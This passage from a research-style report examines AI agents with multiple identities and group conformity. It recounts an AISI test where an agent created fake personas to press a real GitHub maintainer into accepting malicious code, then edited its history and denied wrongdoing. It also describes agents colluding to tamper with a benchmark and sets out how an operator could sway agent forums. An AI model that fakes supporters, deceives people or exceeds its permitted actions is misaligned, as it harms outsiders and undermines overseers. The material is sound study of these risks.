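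The investigators considered this deliberate cooperation. They quoted agents passing answers to one another and described one that sacrificed its own results to help another that had fallen behind. The wiki's volunteer moderator noticed the flood on 2 June and spent weeks deleting pages by hand, at one point about 100 a day. The moderator restored the front page at least nine times after agents overwrote it. One agent tried to impersonate the moderator with a username containing a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one.

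That impersonation was a plain case of false identity, but the rest of the episode doesn't fit the idea of a Sybil attack well. A single company was behind thousands of names, but nobody on the wiki was counting votes or opinions, and many agents openly put "OpenAI" or "Agent" in their usernames. Counting each name as a separate participant would still overestimate the group by a factor of two or more, even though some of the 3,103 names belonged to other agents that weren't taking the test and only posted links. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) estimates that there were about 876 test runs, based on a random calendar marker that the test attached to each one. Other methods gave between 800 and 1,400.

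### How coordinated were they?

Murtuza tested the investigators' account statistically, using pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours of each other. If agents were answering one another, pairs by two different names should be more common than chance would produce. To estimate how many such pairs would occur by chance, Murtuza shuffled the names randomly among the edits 2,000 times and recounted the pairs after each shuffle.

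The first test for coordination could produce only one answer, because the program had discarded the pairs with matching names before the test began. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different names, and the result was highly significant, which seemed to confirm coordination. Murtuza noticed the mistake because the number of pairs with different names exactly equalled the total.

In the corrected test, the two edits came from different names in 24,052 of 27,162 pairs, or 89%. Random shuffling produced a higher share, so the agents were more likely than chance to follow up their own edits. Murtuza attributes this to many agents building up long pages in several sittings.

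This doesn't refute the investigators, because the test measures only whether different agents' edits cluster in time. If one agent edits a page five times in an hour and leaves an answer that ten others read later without writing anything near it, the pair test records only the five edits. Murtuza also searched the text for the agents' own vocabulary, such as "relay", "cohort" and "confirmed", and found it in 4,320 edits, almost a third of the total. Of these, 132 were checked, and all contained at least one of the stronger terms. The terms show that agents were writing messages for others, but not that anyone used the messages. Agents under 53 names also recreated pages that the moderator had deleted.

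De Marzo and colleagues asked how much of the group's behaviour required a plan. They studied how each new agent chose a page to write on, a name to use and the wording of its message. The wiki's list of recent edits was almost the only way to find a page, and agents chose each page roughly in proportion to its share of that list. A page with 20 of the last 100 edits had about a 20% chance of being chosen next. Once a few agents had written on a page, the number who had done so made little difference to its chance of being chosen.

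Names followed the same pattern. The 1,201 names on the test-related pages were built from only 256 pieces, such as "Research", "Helper" and "Scout". If a fifth of the last thirty names included "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers' names did too.

De Marzo and colleagues used a formula for how agents choose wording. Suppose a word has two forms, such as "CONFIRMED" and "confirmed", and s is the share of its uses on the page so far that are in capitals. The chance that a newcomer uses capitals is a + (1 − a − b) × s, where a is the chance of using capitals when the page has none, and b is the chance of using lower case when the page has only capitals. In this case a was 0.14. If b were also 0.14 and three-quarters of the uses on the page were in capitals, the newcomer would use capitals 68% of the time. Agents mostly copied the wording already on the page, but their own habits had some influence.

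Models based on these rules, which include no friendships, leaders or goals, reproduced how agents gathered on a few pages and how each page developed its own style. They don't explain why agents wrote down answers for others, since that was not one of the three choices. The copying model and the investigators' account can both be right if agents shared answers on purpose and picked up their customs by imitation.

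The evidence for copying is also limited, because the edit history shows what was visible to an agent but not what it read, and agents running on similar models may use the same words without copying. Lütje later obtained the server's record of page requests, which helps a little. Among newcomers who used the group's coordination labels although the first page they wrote on had none, 40% had earlier requested another page with such a label, compared with 32% of newcomers who didn't use one. Lütje first took this difference as evidence that the labels spread from page to page, but withdrew that interpretation because the choice of page could also explain it.

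De Marzo and colleagues warn that such a population is easy to steer, because whoever writes first, or while the others are quiet, sets the custom for those who come later. An attacker on this wiki would not have needed many identities, since a single account that made 30 of the last 100 edits to a page would have drawn about as many agents there as 30 accounts that made one edit each. However, the agents copied page choices, names and spellings, and an agent that copies a spelling may still check an answer before copying it.

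It is also unclear whether the cooperation helped. Answers often appeared hours before a later group of agents needed them, but Lütje compared 510 groups and found no reliable link between how much they coordinated and how far they visibly got in the test. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the answers were correct.

### An agent that invented its own supporters

People set up the extra accounts on Moltbook, but in the third case an agent did so without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise between 25 and 28 July 2026. Agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them,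 in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and submitted the code as a proposed change, then created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent denied wrongdoing and swapped in a new version of the malicious code while claiming to have fixed a mistake.

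This is a Sybil attack in which a single agent poses as several participants. It used far fewer fake participants than the campaigns described earlier, but it only had to persuade one person. In a small project, two or three apparently independent users asking for a change can make up most of the visible opinion.

Several agents have also appeared to be a single user. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had made. Later agents found the instructions and followed them.

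People stopped the attack, with some luck. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in a secure, isolated environment. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine and shut down all the runs within an hour. There was no live monitoring of the agents, and the attempt had gone on for days. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases human vigilance had narrowly prevented it.

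The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to deceive people, so the incident shows that a capable model can come up with fake supporters as a means to an end. It does not show how often a model would do so in ordinary use.

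### Did the model think the people were real?

Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas" and said that they were part of the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, the incident would be weak evidence of its willingness to deceive real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated websites to test whether the mistake was honest.

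Mythos 5 had been working from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to sixteen statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue. When asked, with about four such statements in the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all sixteen statements. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 samples.

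Five of the six other models in the replays also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. An agent's assurance that it would never invent supporters is therefore poor evidence of what it will do during a difficult task.

Mythos 5's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human programmers who use Claude have such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that all of them favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it is caused by training that rewards finishing tasks, though they had no access to the details of that training.

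To check whether the incident was a one-off, the researchers also put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also looked for earlier stages, such as creating a fake identity.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
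| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

When Mythos 5 did not complete the attack, its stated reasons were mainly practical obstacles. In one run, it could not pass the test GitHub uses to stop automated programs from opening accounts. Opus 5 and the later Anthropic models mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task.

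AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities. Its task did not permit this, even in a simulated world. The figure for this model is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated that the responses it received were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed the people were real.

The low figures for Anthropic's newer models raise the opposite doubt, because those models recognized that they might be in a test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would score close to zero in these simulations but could still invent supporters on a real site. Anthropic published a separate investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*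 (2026), on the same day in October that AISI released its findings. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested but disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say that their results can't settle the question.

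## Do AI agents change their answers because others agree?

When Mythos 5 invented supporters on GitHub, it had to persuade a person. On a forum such as Moltbook, the readers are agents too. An operator who fakes agreement there relies on conformity, which is when a model switches from the answer it gives alone to the one its peers give.

Much of the research imitates experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after a group of actors had all named the same wrong line. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), people repeated the wrong answer about 32% of the time. People might conform because they take the others' answers as evidence, or only because they want to fit in. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) tested for the second kind of conformity by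 having models vote on questions with no correct answer, and reports that they conformed there too.

### One false voice in a group of ten

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in a chatroom to discuss one factual question for 16 rounds. One question was who wrote the novel *The Kraken Wakes*. The right answer is John Wyndham, and the planted false answer was Muriel Spark. Zero, one or three of the ten agents were adversaries that argued for the false answer whenever the subject came up. The other agents had ordinary personas and were not warned about the adversaries. Each agent posted once per round and could see the last five rounds.

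After every round, Huang and colleagues asked each honest agent the factual question in a separate call. The call included the agent's persona and the recent discussion, but the reply never appeared in the chat. Another model then labelled the reply as true, false, mixed or uncertain. They ran each of 143 questions on six models, having picked questions for which a model rarely gives the planted answer unprompted.

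Without an adversary, 0.6% of the honest agents ended on the false answer. With one adversary, 44.8% did, and with three, 60.5%. In a typical room, one adversary won over about four of nine honest agents, and three won over about four of seven. The two extra adversaries raised the share by only 15.7 percentage points, and repetition may explain part of that increase, because tripling the adversaries also tripled their messages, from 16 to 48.

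The honest majority did little to protect agents from the adversary. Huang and colleagues also paired one adversary with a single honest agent, so the adversary wrote half of the messages instead of a tenth. On the same questions, 45.6% of the lone honest agents ended on the false answer, compared with 39.3% of the honest agents in the larger group. This difference could be due to chance.

One reason is that the honest agents spread the claim themselves. In rooms with three adversaries, an agent that did not yet hold the false answer had a 9% chance of switching in a given round if no other honest agent had switched, and a 66% chance if five or more had. Some of this gap must come from differences between the questions, since a claim that is easy to believe will convert many agents at once. The number of agents who agree may well matter, but an attacker can start with one account and rely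 on converted honest agents to add to that number.

The models also switched answers quickly. Five of the six reached half of their final switching rate within one round, and about 80% of the switching had happened by round four. A moderator who reads a thread the next day would be too late to prevent most of it.

Being able to answer correctly beforehand did not reliably keep agents from changing their answers. Two of the models, Tencent's Hy3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, could each correctly answer 85% of one set of factual questions. Against three adversaries, Hy3 agents abandoned 25% of those correct answers, while GPT-OSS-120B agents abandoned 80%.

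These figures come from a setting that favours the attacker. All ten agents in a room ran on the same base model, and most of the six models were small or built to be cheap. No agent had the job of checking facts. A forum with mixed models, one of which looks things up, might do much better.

### What agents answer in private and what they post

Honest agents adopted the false answer far more often than their posts showed. With three adversaries present, they gave it privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Agents that held the false answer usually hedged in their posts or ignored the claim. In a discussion of where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, an agent called Grace privately gave the planted answer, Orchies. In the chat, Grace remarked that many others had come across Amsterdam, the correct answer, and asked what explained the discrepancy.

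Agents that still held the true answer were not much more outspoken. They rejected the false claim in 61.9% of their turns. In the rest, they hedged, changed the subject or went along with it.

Of the false private answers, 87.7% were already there before the round began, so few of them can differ from the agent's post merely because the agent changed its answer after posting, rather than because it was hiding something. The private question also asked agents to draw on both their knowledge and the discussion, so an agent might only have been summarising the discussion. Huang and colleagues therefore asked again for the agent's own view, and 86.4% of the false answers stayed false.

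"Belief" here means only the answer a model gives with the discussion in its context. Grace might well answer Amsterdam in a fresh conversation, but that hardly matters for an agent that acts on what it has just read. The public figure is less certain than the private one, because the model that labelled the posts could easily miss an implied endorsement.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports the reverse pattern. YS gave 16 of 20 agents a private objection to a group norm, such as a return-to-office rule, and had them discuss it in public. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of the agents with objections posted something supportive or neutral. Then a newcomer openly objected and asked whether anyone else agreed. For seven of the eight models, open opposition then rose markedly in at most 26% of the scenarios.

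The two results conflict less than they seem to. YS's agents were instructed to hold certain opinions and to want to fit in. YS asked for their private views before the discussion, so those answers can't show whether they changed their minds later. The scoring also counted neutral remarks as conformity. Removing the instructions about fitting in lowered the rates only to between 52% and 92%. Huang's agents had no assigned opinions, only their own knowledge. In either case, what agents post is a poor guide to what they would answer if asked alone.

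### Does a larger majority persuade more?

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) varied the number of peers who gave a wrong answer. They asked 23 open-weight models each question twice, the second time after telling the model what its peers had answered. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that the models changed to the peers' wrong answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, GPQA is a set of hard science questions, and SimpleQA asks for obscure facts without offering options.

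| What the model was shown | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers, each claiming certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers, with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

One wrong peer had between half and two-thirds as much effect as four. This fits the chatroom result, where one adversary did about three-quarters as much damage as three. Peers were less persuasive when they claimed to be certain, so an operator gains nothing by having its accounts claim certainty.

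Some of the dropped answers were lucky guesses, which a model has no basis for keeping. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that a model had kept when one peer contradicted it. When four peers contradicted it, the model still dropped 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

The rate at which models conformed ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% on MMLU. The subject of the question mattered more than the model's accuracy, which predicted conformity to some extent, and model size did not predict it. Models conformed most when they could not check an answer, as with dates and figures, so false claims about obscure numbers are the easiest to plant.

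The number of adversaries matters more when agents meet one at a time than when every agent sees every wrong answer, as in the experiments above. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had twelve agents on a small Llama model repeatedly decide whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. Agents met in random pairs, remembered their last five meetings and were told to match their partner. The adversaries always chose "dismiss". The honest agents' probability of choosing "dismiss" was 60.6% with two adversaries in the group, 65.8% with four and 68.5% with five, an increase of between two and three percentage points per added adversary.

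Magistrali and Shani predicted these figures to within one point before running the attacks. If k of the twelve agents are adversaries and honest agents dismiss at rate m, the chance that any remembered choice is a dismissal is ((12 − k)m + k)/12, or 77% with four adversaries and m at 65%. The researchers knew from earlier rounds without adversaries how often an agent dismisses when it remembers zero to five dismissals. Averaging over those cases gives a new rate for the honest agents, and the forecast is the value of m at which the new rate equals m. A forum's operator could in principle use ordinary logs in the same way to estimate how many fake accounts its agents could withstand.

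Average behaviour returned close to its old level once honest agents replaced the adversaries, even after thirty rounds of pressure. In He and colleagues' simulation of Reddit users, however, some of the shift remained. An agent that remembers only five meetings soon loses all record of an attack, whereas a forum keeps its old posts.

### When a committed minority changes a convention

Agents may need to agree on questions that have no right answer, such as which label to use for a bug or which format to post in. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this kind of agreement with a naming game. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter. They gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't, and each remembers its last five rounds. Groups of 24 agents settled on a shared letter without anyone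 telling them to.

The researchers then added agents that always used a different letter. The whole population switched to that letter once these committed agents exceeded a certain share, while smaller shares only produced a mixture of letters. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. Among the models, it ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% (a majority).

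Much of this range comes from which letter the committed agents promote. Once they start playing, models favour some letters over others, and moving a population towards a favoured letter takes far fewer committed agents than moving it away. One model abandoned its less favoured convention with no committed agents. An attacker who promotes an answer the model already favours may need hardly any accounts.

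The influence of committed agents also depends on their position in the network. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbours. The simulation used response patterns recorded from four models, including GPT-4o, because querying the models at every step would have cost too much. On the network with the most uneven connections, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they held the least connected positions. Three hundred accounts in the best-connected positions could therefore have the same effect as about 1,600 placed at random.

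These agents earned points for matching and had no facts to defend, so the thresholds don't carry over to factual claims. But He and colleagues saw a similar difference on political topics between ordinary agents and one whose posts reached everybody. An adversary can sway the group alone if everyone reads its posts, but it needs other adversaries or a good position in the network if it meets agents one at a time.

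### Displayed votes

A vote count shows an agent directly how many accounts support something. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of vote counts with 48 newly generated songs, presented as titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with favourite genres. It looked at all 48 titles, picked four songs to read, and could recommend any number of them.

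The experiment used 168,480 agents across 13 models. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents saw no recommendation counts. Eight groups of 720 saw how often earlier agents in the same group had recommended each song, with the titles in random order. Another eight groups of 720 saw the titles sorted by that count.

Without counts, separate halves of the population recommended nearly the same songs. With counts, different groups favored different songs, although the model, songs and instructions were the same. A song's early lead attracted readers, some of whom then recommended the song too. The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the group without counts did. This held for 12 of the 13 models when the order was random and for all 13 when the list was sorted.

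Hashemi and colleagues compared the results with Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people downloaded songs by unknown bands. The models' shares moved further from those of independent judges than people's did. By a standard measure, they moved on average nine times as far when the order was random and four times as far when the list was sorted. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones did. Among the models, later choices were about as likely to move away from that appeal as toward it. The comparison is loose because the people heard music while the agents read lyrics, and the people chose how many songs to try.

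More capable models herded less. The eight models that don't reason before answering moved two to three times as far from independent judgement as the five that do. GPT-5 came close to the human level with sorted lists, while the small Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far as people did.

No recommendation in this experiment was fake. The experiment shows that early counts influence later agents, and planted counts seem likely to do the same, since an agent can't tell planted counts from real ones. An operator whose 30 accounts arrive first could give one song 30 recommendations before anyone else votes. Nobody in the study tried this, though, and in one case in a later test, a planted vote had no effect.

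*Bias Cascade* (2026) had model-driven readers vote in turn on a comment about library opening hours. The comment started with a score of −1, 0 or +1. Among people, an early upvote is known to attract more upvotes. In this test every reader upvoted every time, giving final scores of 11, 12 and 13, so the planted vote changed the result only by its own one point. If a model approves of everything, other votes can't change how it votes, although a vote count could still influence which posts it opens.

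The number of fake accounts matters most where a site counts and ranks their input. In a short discussion that every agent reads in full, one account that keeps repeating a claim has most of the influence that several accounts would have.

### Whose agreement counts

The labels attached to a persona also affect how far agents follow it. Soffer and colleagues showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. With no labels, the models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of cases. The rate rose to 16.7% when the peers were labeled as members of the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they were labeled as members of another group.

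Telling a model that it was in Group Blue and its peers were in Group Green cut conformity to 4.2%, even though the groups were meaningless. In another version, models followed a majority labelled as fellow AI assistants more than an unlabelled one, but they didn't discount a human majority as they did Group Green.

Asch found that a single ally who gave the right answer cut human conformity from 32% to about 5.5%. The models responded quite differently:

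| Wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally from the model's own group | Correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

A dissenter from the majority's own group who gave the right answer had almost no effect on the model's answers. When the dissenter was an outsider, the model became more likely to repeat its own group's mistake. An honest dissenter on a forum could therefore make agents more likely to accept a wrong answer if they see the dissenter as an outsider.

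Dissent helped more in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, where a single peer with the correct answer lowered conformity by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16 points on SimpleQA. A peer who gave a different wrong answer from the majority barely helped, so the benefit came from seeing the correct answer. The studies used different models, group sizes and questions, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

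An operator can increase conformity by labeling its existing accounts instead of creating more. Soffer and colleagues found that describing the seven wrong peers as "safety-aligned" raised conformity from 13.3% to 19.6%, a larger rise than the shared group label produced. An operator can add such a description to a persona's profile for free unless the forum checks it.

### What is known about newer models

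Much of this evidence comes from small or older models, because researchers can run those thousands of times. Hashemi and colleagues give the best reason to expect improvement, because the 13 models they tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Outcomes for these three were slightly more predictable than for people when the lists were sorted, but outcomes for all 13 models were less predictable than for people when the counts appeared in random order.

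More capable models don't resist group pressure in every setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to resist it when recommending songs, but in YS's staff-meeting discussions, 89.5% of the dissenting Sonnet 4.6 agents posted nothing against the norm, a higher rate than for the much older GPT-4o-mini.

Influence also depends on which model is persuading and which is being persuaded. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) measured how models affected one another in pairs, on a scale where zero means no effect. Gemini 3.1 had an effect of +0.39 on GPT-5.4 Mini but −0.45 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 also had negative effects on Sonnet 4.6. An operator who knew which model a reader ran on could exploit these differences by choosing a persuader to suit it.

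Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. According to Passaro and colleagues, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026 while working together to tamper with a benchmark's scoring. This led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Soffer and colleagues add that the agents called themselves "the swarm" and strongly pressured one another to follow the group's norms. The incident shows that conformity can arise among capable agents at work, but it does not provide a rate to compare with those from the experiments. None of the conformity and herding experiments above included GPT-6 Astra or Mythos 5, the models that invented identities in AISI's tests.

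### Can a reading agent protect itself?

Hussain and Nielbo tested five ways of telling an agent to keep its answer when others disagree, and scored each on two measures. Resistance is the share of correct answers a model keeps when four peers are wrong, and receptivity is the share of wrong answers it corrects when the peers are right. The table shows the change in each measure on MMLU, in percentage points, and includes reasoning for comparison.

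| Method | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate (one peer gives a different wrong answer) | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Reasoning before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 |

The five methods lie close to a single line along which receptivity falls as resistance rises. Hussain and Nielbo designed Anchored Reconsideration to avoid this tradeoff by instructing the model to judge on the merits and leave its own answer only for a reason it can name, but it fell on the same line. An instruction can make a model trust itself more, but the model can't use it to determine which of two equally confident groups is right.

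Reflection prevents about 8 wrong answers per 100 cases where the model is right and its peers are wrong, but it also prevents about 15 corrections per 100 cases where the model is wrong and its peers are right. The instruction therefore improves accuracy overall only if the first kind of case is about twice as common as the second. That could be true in a forum under attack, but under ordinary conditions the instruction would do more harm than good.

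A plain warning that some accounts may be fake would probably run into the same problem. Huang and colleagues gave their honest agents no warning, and they say an early prompt to correct the false claim still needs to be tested. *Four Bridges* (2026) illustrates the harm suspicion can do in newer models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. In a game where one agent knew which room was deadly, agents that voiced doubt about an honest warning entered that room more often than agents that didn't.

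When Soffer and colleagues had their models reason step by step, conformity to the unlabelled majority fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and most of the effects of group labels disappeared. But the majority in those tests was always wrong, so a model that had become less likely to change its answer for any reason would have scored just as well. According to Soffer and colleagues, *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that reasoning also made models less likely to accept a correct consensus.

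Hussain and Nielbo can partly explain the mixed results. In the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In the 37 subjects that depend on recall, it had no measurable effect on either. Reasoning gives the model evidence that didn't come from its peers when it works through a sum, but not when it tries to recall who wrote a novel.

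Seeing other agents' reasons may help as well. In one of Magistrali and Shani's scenarios, an attack raised honest agents' dismissals by 21 points when those agents could see only one another's choices, but it had no clear effect when each choice came with a one-sentence reason. In other runs the adversaries still won, though usually later.

A forum can also hide its vote counts, which removed the herding entirely in Hashemi and colleagues' experiment. But this also hides honest votes, which are useful when many separate parties cast them. Hiding the counts is not enough if the forum still sorts posts by them, since the order conveys much of the same information. Sorting the list increased the distance from independent judgement by 65% on average in all the models except Claude Sonnet 4.6.

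Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting each agent's answer before it sees anyone else's. This works only if the system then uses those first answers. Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, had groups of three agents answer logic puzzles alone and then discuss them. Compared with people in 500 similar chats, the agents followed majorities more, brought up less of what only one member had noticed, and settled on an answer earlier. When exactly one agent started with the right answer, about half of the groups finished below that agent's initial score, and human groups did no better. Prompts meant to improve the discussion helped only modestly.

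A majority vote after a discussion can add to the errors that peer pressure causes. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), six models judged whether items were harmful. When their peers stayed silent, the average model wrongly flagged 56.5% of harmless items and the majority vote only 43%, so voting cancelled out some of the errors. When the peers gave wrong verdicts, the average model flagged 87.5% of the harmless items, and the majority vote flagged all 1,483 because the models that were still right about an item were always outvoted.

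Agents can't check most forum claims by working out the answer or relying on memory. For these claims, Hussain and Nielbo expect a search or a tool to supply evidence from outside the group, which reasoning can't do. They haven't tested this, and it would work only if the pages the agent finds don't trace back to the same operator as the forum posts.

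## How does a false claim come to look independently confirmed?

Claim laundering means passing a claim through several accounts or pages until readers can't see its single origin and so think it was independently confirmed. Suppose a company that sells backup software invents a claim that version 5 of a rival product deletes archives more than two years old. The company runs five personas on a forum for AI agents.

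| Stage | What a reader finds | What the reader can no longer tell |
|---|---|---|
| First post | One account complains that version 5 deleted its old archives | Nothing yet, since others can question the account |
| Paraphrases | Four more accounts describe similar losses in different words, with no link to the first post | That one operator wrote all five posts |
| Summary page | "Several users report that version 5 deletes old archives" | Which accounts made the claim, and how many |
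| An agent's memory | "Version 5 deletes old archives. Do not upgrade." | That this was ever a report and not an established fact |
| Help page by the same agent, on another site | Advice to copy old archives before upgrading | That the advice rests on the forum |
| Search results | The thread, the summary and the help page | That the three pages depend on one another |

A new agent that looks up version 5 now finds three pages and reports that several sources agree. The company deceived people only in the first two stages. Honest agents carried out the later stages in their ordinary work, much as agents on Moltbook began publishing their own variations of Zenity's posts.

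The paraphrases hide the common author, but a suspicious reader of the thread can still compare the histories of the five accounts. Readers of the summary can't, because it names no accounts. The next day, an agent that kept only the saved note has the conclusion but not the thread it came from. If the forum bans the five accounts a week later and deletes their posts, the summary, the note and the help page all remain.

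### One report counted five times

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a complaint about deleted archives is three times as likely to appear if version 5 has the bug as if it doesn't, and an agent starts by giving the bug a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. One complaint multiplies the odds by 3, which makes them 3 to 9, or 25%.

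Five independent complaints would multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243, which makes them 243 to 9, or 96%. But if four of the complaints are rewritten copies of the first, they would have followed it whether or not the bug existed, so each has a ratio of 1. The correct total is 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 3, and the agent should stay at 25%. (Even that is too generous to an invented claim. If the company would have posted the complaint in either case, the first post has a ratio of 1 as well.)

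An agent rarely knows whether reports are independent, but a small suspicion should change its estimate a lot. Suppose each account reports the bug 75% of the time if it exists and 25% of the time if it doesn't, and let q be the probability that all five reports have one author. The combined ratio is

(0.75q + 0.75⁵(1 − q)) / (0.25q + 0.25⁵(1 − q)).

If the chance q that a single author wrote all five reports is 1%, the reports favor the bug being real by about 70 to 1. At 10% the ratio is 11 to 1, and at 50% it is about 4 to 1. The ratio falls so steeply because five independent accounts would all report a nonexistent bug less than once in a thousand times. If the bug doesn't exist, five matching reports are therefore far more likely to come from a single author, even when single authors are rare.

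### A false report that outlasts its author

Agents can keep a false report going without help from the account that started it. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five agents 120 short stories in which characters move an object. Each agent knew only what one character had seen, but together they knew enough to work out where the object ended up. In one story, Lucas moves a turnip from a green bottle to a green pantry while Hannah watches. In the deceptive version, the agent playing Hannah adds that the turnip later went back to the bottle.

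When everyone was honest, at least three of the other four agents settled on the right place in 72.5% of runs. With one liar, they did so in 14.2%. A majority chose the false place in about half of the failures with a liar, and the group reached no conclusion in the rest. The groups ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok 4.5, and all three models did much worse with a liar present.

Some of this drop is reasonable. Lucas's true report doesn't contradict Hannah's false one, since someone could have moved the turnip after Lucas left. A group that expects honesty should therefore accept the later sighting. But the agents also passed the false report along more readily. By the last of three discussion rounds, agents who had not seen the final move endorsed the liar's location in 70.7% of their statements and the honest witness's in 25.4%.

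Yan and colleagues also measured how far each report had travelled from its source. An agent that cites the original testimony is one step away, and an agent that cites another agent's citation is two steps away. Among agents that had picked up only one of the two reports, the true report was on average 1.33 steps from its source by the last round. The false report was 2.66 steps away, which means agents were by then mostly repeating it from one another.

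In a further test with GPT-5.5, the liar testified and left before the discussion began. The remaining four agents reached the right answer in about 31% of runs, compared with 77.5% when the liar left without testifying. The four therefore had enough evidence of their own, but removing the liar did little good once it had testified.

How often the operator's own accounts repeat a claim also matters, at least for opinions. In the simulated debate about abortion, He and colleagues found that 80 planted agents clearly shifted opinion when they posted in every round, but hardly at all when they posted in every eighth round. An operator who wants to seed a view has to keep posting until others take it up.

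### Misleading agents with true statements

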